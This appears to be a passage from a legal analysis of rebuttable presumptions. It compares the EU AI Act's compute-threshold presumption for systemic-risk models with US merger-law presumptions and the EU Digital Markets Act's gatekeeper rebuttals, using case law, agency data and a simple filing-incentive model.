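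Finkelstein objects that Schauer's account leaves no room for true exceptions. Suppose a sign reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel". The "unless" clause is part of the rule. A doctor who goes in to treat a heart attack is a true exception, because the reason for letting her in comes from outside the rule, and the rule is unchanged afterwards. Finkelstein argues that, on Schauer's account, a judge who recognized even a familiar exception of this kind would be changing the rule. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the related problem of how a rule can survive exceptions that nobody can list in full.

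Whether accepting a company's rebuttal changes the rule depends on the kind of ground the company relies on. The AI Act's proviso for models without systemic risk works like "authorized personnel". A provider that proves its model lacks high-impact capabilities meets a condition already in the law, so accepting its argument leaves the rule unchanged. If a provider instead asked for release because the duties would bankrupt it, it would be relying on a reason from outside the law. Schauer would say that the Commission rewrote the rule if it accepted that reason. Even on Finkelstein's more generous view, the Commission would have created an exception that other struggling companies could invoke.

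Schauer also considered the possibility that it matters little in the long run whether a law starts as a rule or a standard. For example, one US provision on insider trading sets exact limits, such as six months and 10%, while another forbids any "device or artifice to defraud". Judges might soften the first to avoid unjust results and develop firm rules under the second, until the two were about equally strict. Schauer called this the convergence hypothesis and hoped it was false. If it is true, a presumption and a bright-line rule should end up with similar numbers of exceptions wherever the same officials apply them.

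### The defense of broad waivers

Barron and Rakoff respond to the worry about exceptions by defending "big waiver", a much broader power than rebuttal that lets an agency set aside central parts of a statute. For example, the US Department of Education used its waiver power under the No Child Left Behind Act, which tied federal school funding to academic standards and testing, to let states pursue reforms that the Act did not originally provide for. "Little waiver", by contrast, handles unusual cases, such as a conflict between national security and the protection of an endangered species.

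They argue that this power encourages legislatures to write specific rules. A legislature that fears being stuck with a mistake may enact a vague standard or nothing at all, but it can be more precise if an agency can correct the rule later. The precise rule remains useful as a baseline even after the agency has lifted it, because an agency that must do something as effective as a detailed statutory scheme has clearer instructions than one told only to be effective. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Peter Shane (2013) adds that the detail gives courts more to measure a waiver against.

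If some governments accepted the AI Act's 10^25 threshold only because companies could contest it, the alternative was no threshold, and a few mistaken exemptions may be acceptable in return for having one. Barron and Rakoff concede that the same logic can work badly, since Congress can pass a strict rule it knows to be unworkable, take credit for it, and leave the executive to take the blame for lifting it.

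They also describe a hypothetical "biggest waiver", which an agency could grant to large groups without an application or a specific finding of fact, on conditions it chooses. To rebut the presumption under Article 52, a provider has to apply and the Commission has to decide whether a fact is true. The decision covers one model and carries no conditions of the Commission's choosing. Judged by its text, the presumption is therefore much closer to little waiver. It would move toward the biggest waiver if the Commission started exempting models in exchange for promises.

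The defense of big waiver depends heavily on judicial review, and other scholars are less confident about it. Greve and Parrish, in *Administrative Law Without Congress*, believe that administrative law no longer responds adequately to modern executive government. *A Better Defense of Big Waiver* supports the practice but calls Barron and Rakoff's argument for it misguided. Deacon (2016) makes a separate case for letting agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission lift statutory duties. But a court can review a release only if someone brings a case. An AI provider that wins a release will not challenge it, and others may not know about it. Barron and Rakoff's argument is therefore more persuasive for public waivers than for confidential rebuttals.

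### An illustration of who files

A small model with invented numbers shows how these incentives interact. A company files a rebuttal when

chance of success × cost of the duty > cost of rebutting

Suppose 100 models are above the threshold and 20 of them are harmless. The duty costs each company 10 and a rebuttal costs 2, so a company files a rebuttal if its chance of success is above 20%. Rebuttals for harmless models succeed 90% of the time. If rebuttals for risky models succeed 10% of the time, their companies would spend 2 to save an expected 1, so they do not file. Companies file for the 20 harmless models and 18 are exempted, which is close to what the drafters wanted.

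Now suppose the authority becomes more lenient or makes more mistakes, and filings for risky models succeed 30% of the time. Filing is now worth 3 to the companies with risky models, so companies file for all 100 models and 42 escape, including 24 risky ones. Most of the escapes are therefore mistakes, even though the authority rejects 70% of the filings for risky models.

The presumption can also weaken even if the authority's decisions stay as accurate as before. If the cost of the duty rises to 30, a 10% chance of avoiding it is worth 3, which is enough for developers of risky models to start filing again.

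| Cost of the duty | Risky models' chance | Rebuttals filed | Harmless models released | Risky models released | Share of filings that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 30% | 100 | 18 | 24 | 42% |
| 30 | 10% | 100 | 18 | 8 | 26% |

The success rate is a poor measure of erosion. It is highest in the first case, where no risky model is released. Eight risky models had been released by the time the rate fell from 90% to 26%, but an observer who saw only the rate might conclude that the authority had become stricter. To tell the difference, the observer would also need to know how many companies filed and how many of the released models were harmless.

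The third case may also be unstable. With five times as many files and the same staff, the authority would have a fifth of the time for each. Its error rate would probably rise, which would make weak cases even more attractive.

A weak argument can also be worth making for a large developer but not for a small one, because one win can free several of a repeat player's models. With a duty of 10 and a 10% chance of winning, an attempt is worth 1 to a company with one risky model, so it stays out. If a win would also free its next three models, the company has 40 at stake, so the attempt is worth 4 and it files.

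The model assumes, for simplicity, that companies know their chances and care only about expected savings, that all risky models are equally dangerous, and that the duty costs everyone the same.

### Safe harbors and the pull of the edge

Safe harbors create a different incentive, since a company can settle its position by changing its conduct instead of arguing. Morse predicts that people will move their conduct to the edge of a safe harbor. Her example, reported by the University of Texas School of Law, is lobbyists who know that the government will not question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. They will tend to spend $10, "no more and no less". In eight years as a tax lawyer, Morse saw clients reshape merger deals to fit inside a safe harbor when the law did not require it.

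A safe harbor draws people toward its limit from both sides. If the limit is $10, a lobbyist who would have spent $14 cuts back to be certain of approval, and one who would have spent $6 out of caution can now spend $10 without risk. Whether the safe harbor improves conduct on balance depends on how many people were on each side of the limit and how much harm the extra spending does.

A presumption should mainly lead those just above its threshold to move below it. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a reason to trim it to just under 10^25. One planning 6 × 10^24 gains less from scaling up toward the threshold, because the Commission can still designate a model below it. So a safe harbor should produce a cluster at its edge with fewer cases on both sides, while a presumption should produce a gap just above the threshold. Statistical studies of such clustering, which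 economists call bunching, can test this.

Morse's 2025 article adds that a safe harbor can change the law without anyone noticing. When intermediaries treat its edge as a limit, as school districts in Texas did, the rule becomes stricter in practice without a vote, and the people harmed may have no official decision to appeal.

Morse thinks injured people can often sue the intermediary and sometimes the government. She would have courts strike down a safe harbor in some cases, for example when it produces an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled. These remedies depend on victims finding out why they were turned away. The theory therefore predicts that safe harbors are more likely to harden than to erode, at least where cautious intermediaries apply them. A presumption could harden in the same way if, for example, corporate customers rejected every AI model above the threshold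 without waiting to learn whether its provider had rebutted the presumption.

### What the evidence should show

If the filing model is roughly right, the standard of proof should affect who files as well as who wins. In the case where rebuttals for risky models succeed 30% of the time and 24 of those models escape coverage, a stricter standard that halved the chance of success to 15% would make filing worth only 1.5, less than it costs. Companies would stop filing for risky models, and none would escape. But if the chance for harmless models fell from 90% to 60%, companies would still file for them, and eight of the 20 would stay covered instead of two. Presumptions that put the burden of persuasion on the company should therefore attract fewer rebuttals, and leave more false positives, than those that only require some evidence.

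Agencies are likely to grant more exceptions than courts, because an agency that meets the same few companies every month is more exposed to pressure than a court that hears an opponent in each case. But courts follow precedent, so the exceptions they grant are likely to last longer, and a new ground for rebuttal should spread faster once a court has accepted it.

Theory gives conflicting predictions about whether publishing decisions weakens a presumption. Applicants can learn from published decisions what worked before, and on Volokh's account people also learn a simplified version of the principle from them. If that is the main danger, rebuttals should become more common after the first published success, and applicants should cite it on looser and looser grounds. Presumptions should instead weaken more in confidential systems if the main danger is private pressure, and similar companies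 should get different results for no stated reason. Confidentiality would also make those differences much harder to detect.

Officials deciding whether to release someone from a presumption hear no opposing side unless third parties can challenge the release. Presumptions should therefore last longer where a competitor or an injured person can contest a rebuttal, provided that they hear of it in time and have something to gain. The Jones Act suggests that this can hold even when challengers act out of self-interest. Because a competitor may also attack a sound rebuttal, challenges should make a presumption harder to rebut but not always more accurate.

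The cost of filing separates harmless models from risky ones only if it falls within a certain range. Suppose the duty costs 10, and the chance of rebutting the presumption is 90% for harmless models and 10% for risky ones. Filing is then worthwhile only for harmless models if it costs between 1 and 9. Above 9, nobody files, and the presumption works as a bright-line rule. If the duty costs 30, the range is 3 to 27, so a filing cost that was high enough under a light duty can be too low to screen out risky models under a heavier one.

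Delay has much the same effect as a fee if the duties apply in the meantime, as they do under the AI Act. Suppose the duty costs 10, spread evenly over a year, and the decision takes eight months. Winning then saves about 3.3. The developer of a harmless model, with a 90% chance of winning, expects to save 3 and still files, while the developer of a risky model, with a 30% chance, expects to save only 1 and does not. But developers of harmless models who win have already paid two-thirds of the cost, and if the decision took ten months they would not file either.

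A uniform filing cost also favors large companies. A small developer with a harmless model and a duty that costs it 2 would not pay 2 to file, because it would expect to save only 1.8. A large developer with a risky model and a duty that costs it 30 would file even with a 10% chance of success, because it would expect to save 3. If cost determines who rebuts, large companies should file more often than small ones, including with weaker cases.

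## Court decisions on the US presumption against large mergers

The main US merger statute, section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". This is a standard, and a judge applying it must predict how a market will develop. In 1963 the Supreme Court added a presumption based on market share, which is probably the longest-running numerical presumption in competition law. Judges have since made it much easier to rebut, and the enforcement agencies have raised its threshold and later lowered it.

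### Thirty percent of Philadelphia's banking

In 1960 the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area agreed to merge. Two federal regulators and the Attorney General advised that the merger would harm competition, but a third regulator approved it. The government sued the day after the approval. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the merger. The merged bank would have had at least 30% of commercial banking in the city and three neighboring counties, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from about 44% to 59%.

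The Court held that a merger is unlawful if it gives one company an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to harm competition. It reasoned, largely on practical grounds, that businesses needed to know in advance whether a merger was legal and that a full economic inquiry in every case could defeat Congress's purpose. The Court was certain that a 30% share was too large but declined to specify the smallest share that would be too large.

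The merging companies bore a heavy burden, because if their evidence left the judge undecided, they had not proved their case "clearly" and the merger was unlawful. Bank officers testified that competition would stay vigorous, but the Court gave this little weight because they offered no concrete reasons. The banks also pointed out that unhappy customers could turn to 40 other banks in the area. The Court answered that customers have some alternative in any market short of outright monopoly.

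The Court also limited the grounds for rebutting the presumption. The banks had argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for very large loans and would attract business to Philadelphia. The Court refused to weigh such benefits against a loss of local competition, because Congress had forbidden anticompetitive mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike". Companies therefore had little room to bargain with promises of jobs or investment.

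### Smaller shares, then a coal company without coal

Over the next few years the Court ruled against mergers that produced much smaller market shares. In 1966 it ordered the breakup of a merged grocery company with 7.5% of grocery sales in Los Angeles, and ruled against a merger that had created a brewer with 4.49% of national beer sales. Clarence Thomas (1990), then an appeals court judge, wrote in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc* that the Court of this period prohibited virtually any merger between competitors. The presumption was now close to a rule with a threshold far below 30%.

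The Supreme Court began to retreat from the presumption in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974). A coal producer and its successor, General Dynamics, had bought control of another producer, and the government relied mainly on past production figures. The two largest firms would have about half of sales in an already concentrated industry. But one of the merging companies had little coal left in the ground and had already committed it to customers under long-term contracts. The Court ruled for the companies because past sales exaggerated how strongly that company could compete for new business.

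The Court neither reaffirmed nor rejected the word "clearly", but a company could now challenge the basis for the presumption by showing that market share was a poor guide to the future in its industry. In two bank cases in 1974 and 1975, the Court required defendants only to "show" that the statistics were misleading.

Lower courts soon accepted other grounds. In 1977 one court of appeals relied partly on the acquired company's financial weakness, in 1979 another on the buyer's weak market position, and in 1984 a third on how easily new competitors could start collecting trash in Dallas. All of these are reasons to doubt that market shares predict competition, but many more companies can claim financial weakness than can show that they have almost run out of an irreplaceable raw material. The sequence fits the prediction that a published success will lead others to use the same argument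 on looser grounds. The evidence is weak, though, because Thomas collected these cases to show how many kinds of rebuttal had succeeded and did not count the failures.

### *Baker Hughes* and the word "clearly"

*Baker Hughes* concerned rigs for drilling hard rock underground. A Finnish company with an average of 40.8% of US sales wanted to buy a French one with 17.5%. The government argued that the companies could rebut the presumption only by clearly showing that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The trial judge had allowed the purchase without requiring this, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with him.

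In the procedure Thomas described, the government first uses market shares to establish the presumption, and the merging companies must then produce evidence against it. If they produce enough, the government has to offer further evidence of harm and persuade the judge, because the burden of persuasion "remains with the government at all times". A judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced must therefore allow the merger, whereas the 1963 wording would have required the judge to stop it.

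This is close to Thayer's view of presumptions, except that the companies need more evidence when the government's statistics are stronger. A single respectable expert may be enough in a moderately concentrated market, but not when the only two companies in a market are merging.

Thomas objected to requiring a "clear" showing mainly because it would erase the distinction between the two burdens. A company that had to clearly disprove future harm would in effect have to persuade the judge on the central question of the case. He thought this especially unfair because the government could establish the presumption with nothing more than market shares. That reasoning could matter for other presumptions that are easy to establish. The European Commission can establish the AI Act's presumption with one compute figure, so a provider might argue that it shouldn't need evidence that "manifestly" defeats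 the presumption.

The drilling companies had good evidence. American customers bought only 22 rigs in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so each sale moved the seller's market share by two to five percentage points, and one large order could take a company from last place to first. The buyers were sophisticated and usually insisted on several confidential bids. Two competitors entered the market in 1989. The case is therefore a poor example of a court excusing a dangerous merger, but the standard the court set also applies to mergers with weaker defenses.

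The D.C. Circuit had no authority to overrule the Supreme Court. Thomas conceded that the older cases supported the "clear showing" language, but read the later ones as discarding it. The Supreme Court has not revisited the question, so the 1963 wording is still formally in place.

### The concentration index and its thresholds

The Philadelphia decision used the merged firm's share and the combined share of the two largest banks. Since 1982 the agencies have used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 40% adds 1,600, while four with 10% each add a total of 400.

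Suppose six companies have market shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,850. If the two smallest merge, their combined share contributes 400 instead of 100 + 100, and the index rises to 2,050. The increase is always twice the product of the two merging shares, here 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. In *Baker Hughes* the same calculation gives an increase of about 1,428, close to the 1,425 the government reported (from 2,878 to 4,303).

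The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share responsibility for mergers and publish guidelines on when they are likely to object. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges often consult them. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists revisions to the original 1968 version in 1982, 1984, 1992, 1997 and 2010, and describes each as a response to new economic learning and agency practice. Another revision followed in 2023. The main thresholds were:

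| Guidelines | Index after merger | Increase | Agencies' position | Merger from 1,850 to 2,050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | 100 or more | Likely to challenge | Likely challenge |
| 1992 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Presume harm | Presumed harmful |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 | Presume harm | No presumption |
| 2023 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Presume harm | Presumed unlawful |

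The merger in the example meets neither of the 2010 conditions, since 2,050 is below 2,500 and the increase is exactly 200, when it had to be more than 200. The agencies could still have investigated it, because the 2010 guidelines had a middle range in which a merger might raise concerns without being subject to a presumption. Under the 2023 guidelines, the same merger is well above both limits.

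The 2023 guidelines also revived the Philadelphia figure by presuming harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. The example does not meet that test, because the merged company has only 20%. The combined share of the two largest companies also stays at 45%, so the measures used in 1963 would show little change.

While the 2023 revision was still a draft, Citeline's *More Pharma Mergers Will Be Presumed Anticompetitive Under New FTC/DOJ Guidelines* reported that the agencies might struggle to win the additional cases in court. A lower threshold lets the government establish the presumption more often, but it doesn't change the companies' light burden under *Baker Hughes*, which is lightest in markets barely past the new threshold.

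### What the FTC actually challenged

The FTC's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) makes it possible to compare the thresholds with practice. The staff went through internal memos on 264 mergers between competitors, investigated in the fiscal years 1996 to 2011, and recorded whether the agency sought relief in each market affected. The 1992 thresholds applied for most of this time. The index was available for 1,359 markets:

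| Index after merger | Markets | Share challenged | Markets outside oil | Share challenged outside oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 140 | 40% | 43 | 0% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 57 | 60% | 13 | 0% |
| 2,000–2,399 | 117 | 58% | 57 | 35% |
| 2,400–2,999 | 138 | 72% | 103 | 67% |
| 3,000–3,999 | 214 | 71% | 192 | 69% |
| 4,000–4,999 | 119 | 87% | 117 | 87% |
| 5,000–6,999 | 285 | 89% | 274 | 89% |
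| 7,000 and above | 289 | 99% | 277 | 99% |

If the 1992 threshold had been a bright-line rule, the FTC would have challenged mergers in every market where they left the index at 1,800 or more and raised it by at least 100. It challenged 995 of the 1,204 such markets, or 83%. But outside the oil industry, it challenged none of the 13 markets it investigated just above the threshold, where the index was between 1,800 and 1,999 and the increase was at least 100.

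The merger in the worked example falls in the group of markets where the index was between 2,000 and 2,399 and rose by 200 to 299. The FTC challenged mergers in 7 of these 15 markets, but in only 2 of the 9 outside oil. So years before the 2010 guidelines raised the official threshold from 1,800, the FTC was already using a much higher one for most industries.

All 90 challenges in markets below 2,000 were in oil, including 56 below the threshold. All 283 oil markets came from just 17 investigations, so a few very large mergers may account for most of the difference between oil and other industries.

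For the 186 investigations that involved no more than three markets, the staff also recorded whether new competitors could enter easily. The FTC brought no challenge in any of the 45 markets where the staff judged entry to be easy, even though the merger would have left only two significant competitors in ten of them. This group of investigations included 247 markets past the 1992 threshold. The FTC brought no challenge in 74 of them, and the staff had found easy entry in 39 of those 74. Many companies seem to defeat the presumption inside the agency, without having to persuade a judge. However, the staff wrote the memos to advise on whether to bring a challenge, so an official who wanted to close a case had a reason to describe entry as easy.

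Customer complaints mattered almost as much. The FTC challenged mergers in 111 of the 114 markets where it had received strong, credible complaints, compared with 53 of the 122 where it had not. Customers have an interest in stopping a harmful merger and usually know the market well, so they supply some of the opposition an authority lacks when it hears only from the company.

These figures cover only mergers that the FTC investigated in depth. Most mergers with a low index never reach that stage, so the overall challenge rate for mergers that leave the index below 1,800 is far lower than 40%. The staff also counted a merger as challenged if the companies abandoned it after a full investigation. The percentages therefore show how often the FTC objected, not how often it would have won.

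### The presumption since 2023

The 2023 guidelines have remained in effect under a new administration. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would keep them, arguing that "stability is good for the enforcement agencies" and that rewriting them would be expensive. The Justice Department took the same position, and the heads of both agencies called the guidelines "not perfect", according to the law firm Reed Smith. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, still treats them as current. In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the agency was using them to assess mergers between AI companies (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

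Courts have continued to apply the presumption. In *FTC v. Tapestry* (2024), a federal judge in New York stopped the owner of the handbag maker Coach from buying the owner of Michael Kors. In *FTC v. Kroger* (2024), a judge in Oregon stopped the merger of two of the largest American supermarket chains. In both cases the market shares established the presumption and the companies failed to rebut it. Kroger had offered to sell 579 stores to a wholesaler, but the judge doubted that the buyer could replace the lost competition.

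A similar offer succeeded in *FTC v. GTCR* (2025). A judge in Illinois allowed an investment firm to buy Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, after the companies arranged to sell part of the overlapping business. By contrast, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not let a provider rebut the presumption by pointing to steps it has taken to make its model safe.

Most such arrangements never come before a judge. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026) report in *Merger Control 2026* that both agencies now emphasize remedies that let mergers close. Omeed Assefi, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division for part of 2026, preferred that companies sell businesses because this spares officials and courts "costly monitorship". Selling one of two overlapping businesses to a capable competitor can remove the increase in concentration, in which case the agency has not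 made an exception to the presumption. If the buyer is weak, competition declines even though the market shares look acceptable. How well the presumption protects competition then depends on how carefully officials choose buyers, and counting court rulings would not reveal this.

States can sue under the federal merger statute without the federal agencies' consent, so a lenient federal official cannot completely release a company from it. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes a number of federal settlements in that period, while state attorneys general challenged Nexstar's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery. Article 52 of the AI Act has no equivalent to these independent state suits.

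The FTC has also given up some control over its cases. It used to be able to try mergers before its own administrative judges, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that it now challenges them exclusively in federal court. Federal judges, who do not deal with the same companies every month, will therefore decide what counts as a sufficient rebuttal.

### A balancing test or a working presumption?

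One view is that the presumption has weakened into a balancing test. In 1963 the Court wanted to avoid a broad economic investigation, whereas *Baker Hughes* called for a comprehensive one and described market concentration as "a convenient starting point". On this view, the presumption does little more than make the companies produce their evidence first. The FTC figures offer some support. If the threshold mattered, the rate of challenges should jump at 1,800, where the threshold begins, but outside the oil industry the rate stayed at zero until the index reached 2,000.

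The opposing view is that the presumption still decides cases, because few defendants rebut it. Under the presumption, the government does not have to prove at the outset exactly how a merger would raise prices, and companies such as Tapestry and Kroger lost once it applied. The FTC challenged mergers in 93% of the markets it investigated that had a concentration index of 4,000 or more, and companies that expect a challenge may drop a planned merger or never propose one.

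The claim about successful rebuttals is hard to test using court decisions, because the agencies choose which cases to bring and companies choose which to fight. If the agencies sue only when they have strong evidence of harm, defendants will usually lose whether or not a presumption helps the government.

Both views are partly right, because the presumption has been weak near the threshold but has worked almost like a rule in markets close to monopoly. One would expect this if companies need more evidence to rebut the presumption as concentration rises. But the same pattern could arise without a presumption, because officials applying a pure standard would also challenge the most concentrated mergers most often.

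It is also uncertain how much of the change was erosion rather than correction. In 1963 the Court considered its test "fully consonant with economic theory". Economists and judges later came to doubt that a high market share reliably leads to higher prices. If they were right, many of the new rebuttals corrected a bad estimate. Distinguishing correction from leniency would require data on prices after mergers that the agencies and courts allowed, and the FTC's counts do not include those data.

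Congress never banned all mergers above a 30% market share outright. The closest approximation is the period of about eleven years after 1963, when the presumption was nearly impossible to rebut. The presumption's severity may have shortened this period, since judges had a strong reason to look for a way out of a law that condemned a merger by a brewer with less than 5% of national sales. A single history cannot rule out other explanations, such as new justices and new economics.

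Of the two main changes, the higher threshold has been easier to reverse than the lower standard for rebuttal. The agencies raised the threshold in 2010 and restored the earlier one 13 years later by publishing new guidelines. They could not restore the word "clearly", because courts set the burden of proof, and *Baker Hughes* has now shaped merger cases for longer than the stricter standard did. Under the AI Act, the Commission can likewise update the compute threshold by delegated act, but if the Court of Justice lowered the standard for rebuttal, the Commission could not raise it again on its own.

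## Rebuttals under the EU Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, puts duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online services other businesses use to reach their customers. A gatekeeper must, for example, let people change its default settings easily and move their data elsewhere. The European Commission presumes that a company above a certain size is a gatekeeper, but the company can rebut that presumption. This is the closest precedent for the AI Act's presumption, because the Commission decides both kinds of case and uses the DMA's "manifestly" test in its AI guidelines.

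### The size thresholds

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) has three requirements for gatekeepers, all of them standards. Each has a numerical trigger:

| Requirement | Presumed if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover is at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or average market value is at least €75 billion in the last one, and the company offers the same service in at least three member states |
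| Important gateway between businesses and their customers | The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | The service had that many users in each of the last three financial years |

The Act covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, browsers, operating systems and cloud computing. The Commission decides gatekeeper status service by service, so Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows but not for its search engine, Bing.

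The Commission can use delegated acts to change how companies count their users, but not to change the thresholds themselves. Raising those thresholds would require new legislation, whereas the Commission can raise the AI Act's compute threshold on its own.

### Forty-five working days

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which must designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. With its notification, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", its service does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which it operates.

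The Commission can reject these arguments within the 45 days if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. It can also accept them at once or open a market investigation, which takes a further five months according to CERRE (2022), a Brussels think tank. If the company has not rebutted the presumptions by the end of the investigation, the Commission must designate it.

A company cannot avoid designation as a gatekeeper with arguments about market definition or economic efficiency, however strong, as the think tank Bruegel points out. For example, a search engine cannot avoid designation by showing that it saves advertisers money, just as the Philadelphia banks could not defend their merger by pointing to the business it would bring to the city.

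A rebuttal can delay a company's duties under the DMA, but not under the AI Act, whose duties apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal. A DMA gatekeeper has six months to comply after the Commission lists its service, and has no duties for that service before then. Companies designated in September 2023 had to comply by March 2024. The Commission investigated Apple's iMessage until 12 February 2024, and if it had then listed the service, Apple would have had until August. Even an unsuccessful rebuttal can delay compliance by about five months if it leads to an investigation. The "manifestly" test limits this advantage, since the Commission can reject a weak case without investigating it.

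### Twelve releases and three refusals

The European Commission has decided at least 15 rebuttals. The table draws on a review of the early cases on the legal site LexBlog, Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide-and-Seek*, and the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). For X and the two latest Apple services, the table gives the company's argument because these sources do not include the Commission's detailed reasons.

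| Service | Company | Main ground | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | Little control over users' operations | Immediate decision | Accepted, September 2023 |
| Outlook.com | Microsoft | Little control over users' operations | Immediate decision | Accepted, September 2023 |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | Weak lock-in, little help to Samsung's other services | Immediate decision | Accepted, September 2023 |
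| TikTok | ByteDance | Recent challenger, users not locked in | Immediate decision | Rejected, September 2023 |
| Messenger | Meta | Part of Facebook, not a separate service | Immediate decision | Rejected, September 2023 |
| Marketplace | Meta | Part of Facebook, competes with other marketplaces | Immediate decision | Rejected, September 2023 |
| iMessage | Apple | Low use, few business users | Investigation | Accepted, February 2024 |
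| Bing | Microsoft | Under 5% of searches | Investigation | Accepted, February 2024 |
| Edge | Microsoft | Low use, relies on an outside browser engine | Investigation | Accepted, February 2024 |
| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Small in users and revenue | Investigation | Accepted, February 2024 |
| X Ads | X | Small and shrinking | Immediate decision | Accepted, May 2024 |
| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | Small share of advertising budgets | Immediate decision | Accepted, May 2024 |
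| X | X | Small and declining use | Investigation | Accepted, October 2024 |
| Apple Ads | Apple | Not an important gateway | Immediate decision | Accepted, February 2026 |
| Apple Maps | Apple | Not an important gateway | Immediate decision | Accepted, February 2026 |

The Commission accepted 12 of the 15 rebuttals, or 80%. This rate is a poor guide to how a typical service would do, because companies choose which services to contest. Microsoft, for example, filed rebuttals for Outlook.com, Bing, Edge and its advertising business, but not for Windows. Companies that filed later could also learn from earlier decisions, and all five rebuttals filed after February 2024 succeeded. The results are also not independent, since the Commission accepted three of Microsoft's rebuttals in a single decision.

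The share of all large services that escaped designation is more informative. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) covers the first 34 decisions, in which the Commission designated 24 services and released ten. One of the designated services, Apple's iPad operating system, was below the thresholds. Leaving it out and adding the two Apple services from 2026 gives 35 services past the thresholds, of which the Commission released 12, or 34%, a large share for a provision meant to work "exceptionally".

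A high release rate could mean that the Commission has been generous or that the thresholds cover many services that matter little. Deciding between these explanations requires examining the Commission's reasons, starting with its best-known refusal.

### TikTok and the word "manifestly"

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, argued that it reached the €75 billion threshold only because of its business in China, and that TikTok had been losing money in the EU since its launch. It also said that TikTok was a recent challenger to Meta and Alphabet and had no ecosystem of other services to keep users from leaving.

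The General Court of the European Union (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, heard the case under an expedited procedure and upheld the designation in July 2024. The court required a company's arguments to call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". TikTok's rapid growth weakened its case. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since consolidated its position.

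ByteDance also relied on "multi-homing", the use of several platforms at once. The court considered this relevant but not decisive. Bostoen and Monti explain that someone who posts videos on three platforms may do so because each has an audience the others lack, in which case they depend on all three.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used other platforms, according to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok. ByteDance also argued that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it, as Crofts (2026) reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. Courthouse News reported that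 ByteDance's lawyers complained that the presumption was catching fast-growing challengers, and the Commission answered that fast growth was the reason to act early.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel analyzes this opinion in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026). Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", which is more than ByteDance wanted but less than near-certainty. He called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. Under the Act, the Commission "may" investigate arguments that meet the test, but in Biondi's view it cannot reject them without an investigation. The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which had yet to rule when Schrepel wrote.

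Schrepel objects that this reverses the usual method of EU competition law, in which the authority must prove its case and a company can bring new evidence in court. On Biondi's reading, a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance case.

On this reading, the company must first make a compelling case to avoid immediate designation, and then prove its point in the investigation. That is stricter than Thayer's bursting bubble at both stages, and far stricter than the American merger presumption since *Baker Hughes*. If the burden of proof alone determined how many exceptions an authority grants, we would expect few under the Act.

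A final victory for the Commission would not settle how much it can demand from AI developers, because the AI Act does not contain the "manifestly" test.

### Samsung's browser and TikTok

Wolters Kluwer calls the Commission's handling of the rebuttals "irregular". Part of the problem is that Article 3(5) seems to allow any well-supported argument that a service does not meet the requirements, while the preamble limits the Commission to elements that relate directly to the quantitative thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission mostly followed the preamble and dismissed broader arguments. But it accepted Samsung's arguments that its browser did not lock users in and could not give its other services an advantage, after rejecting the same two arguments from ByteDance about TikTok.

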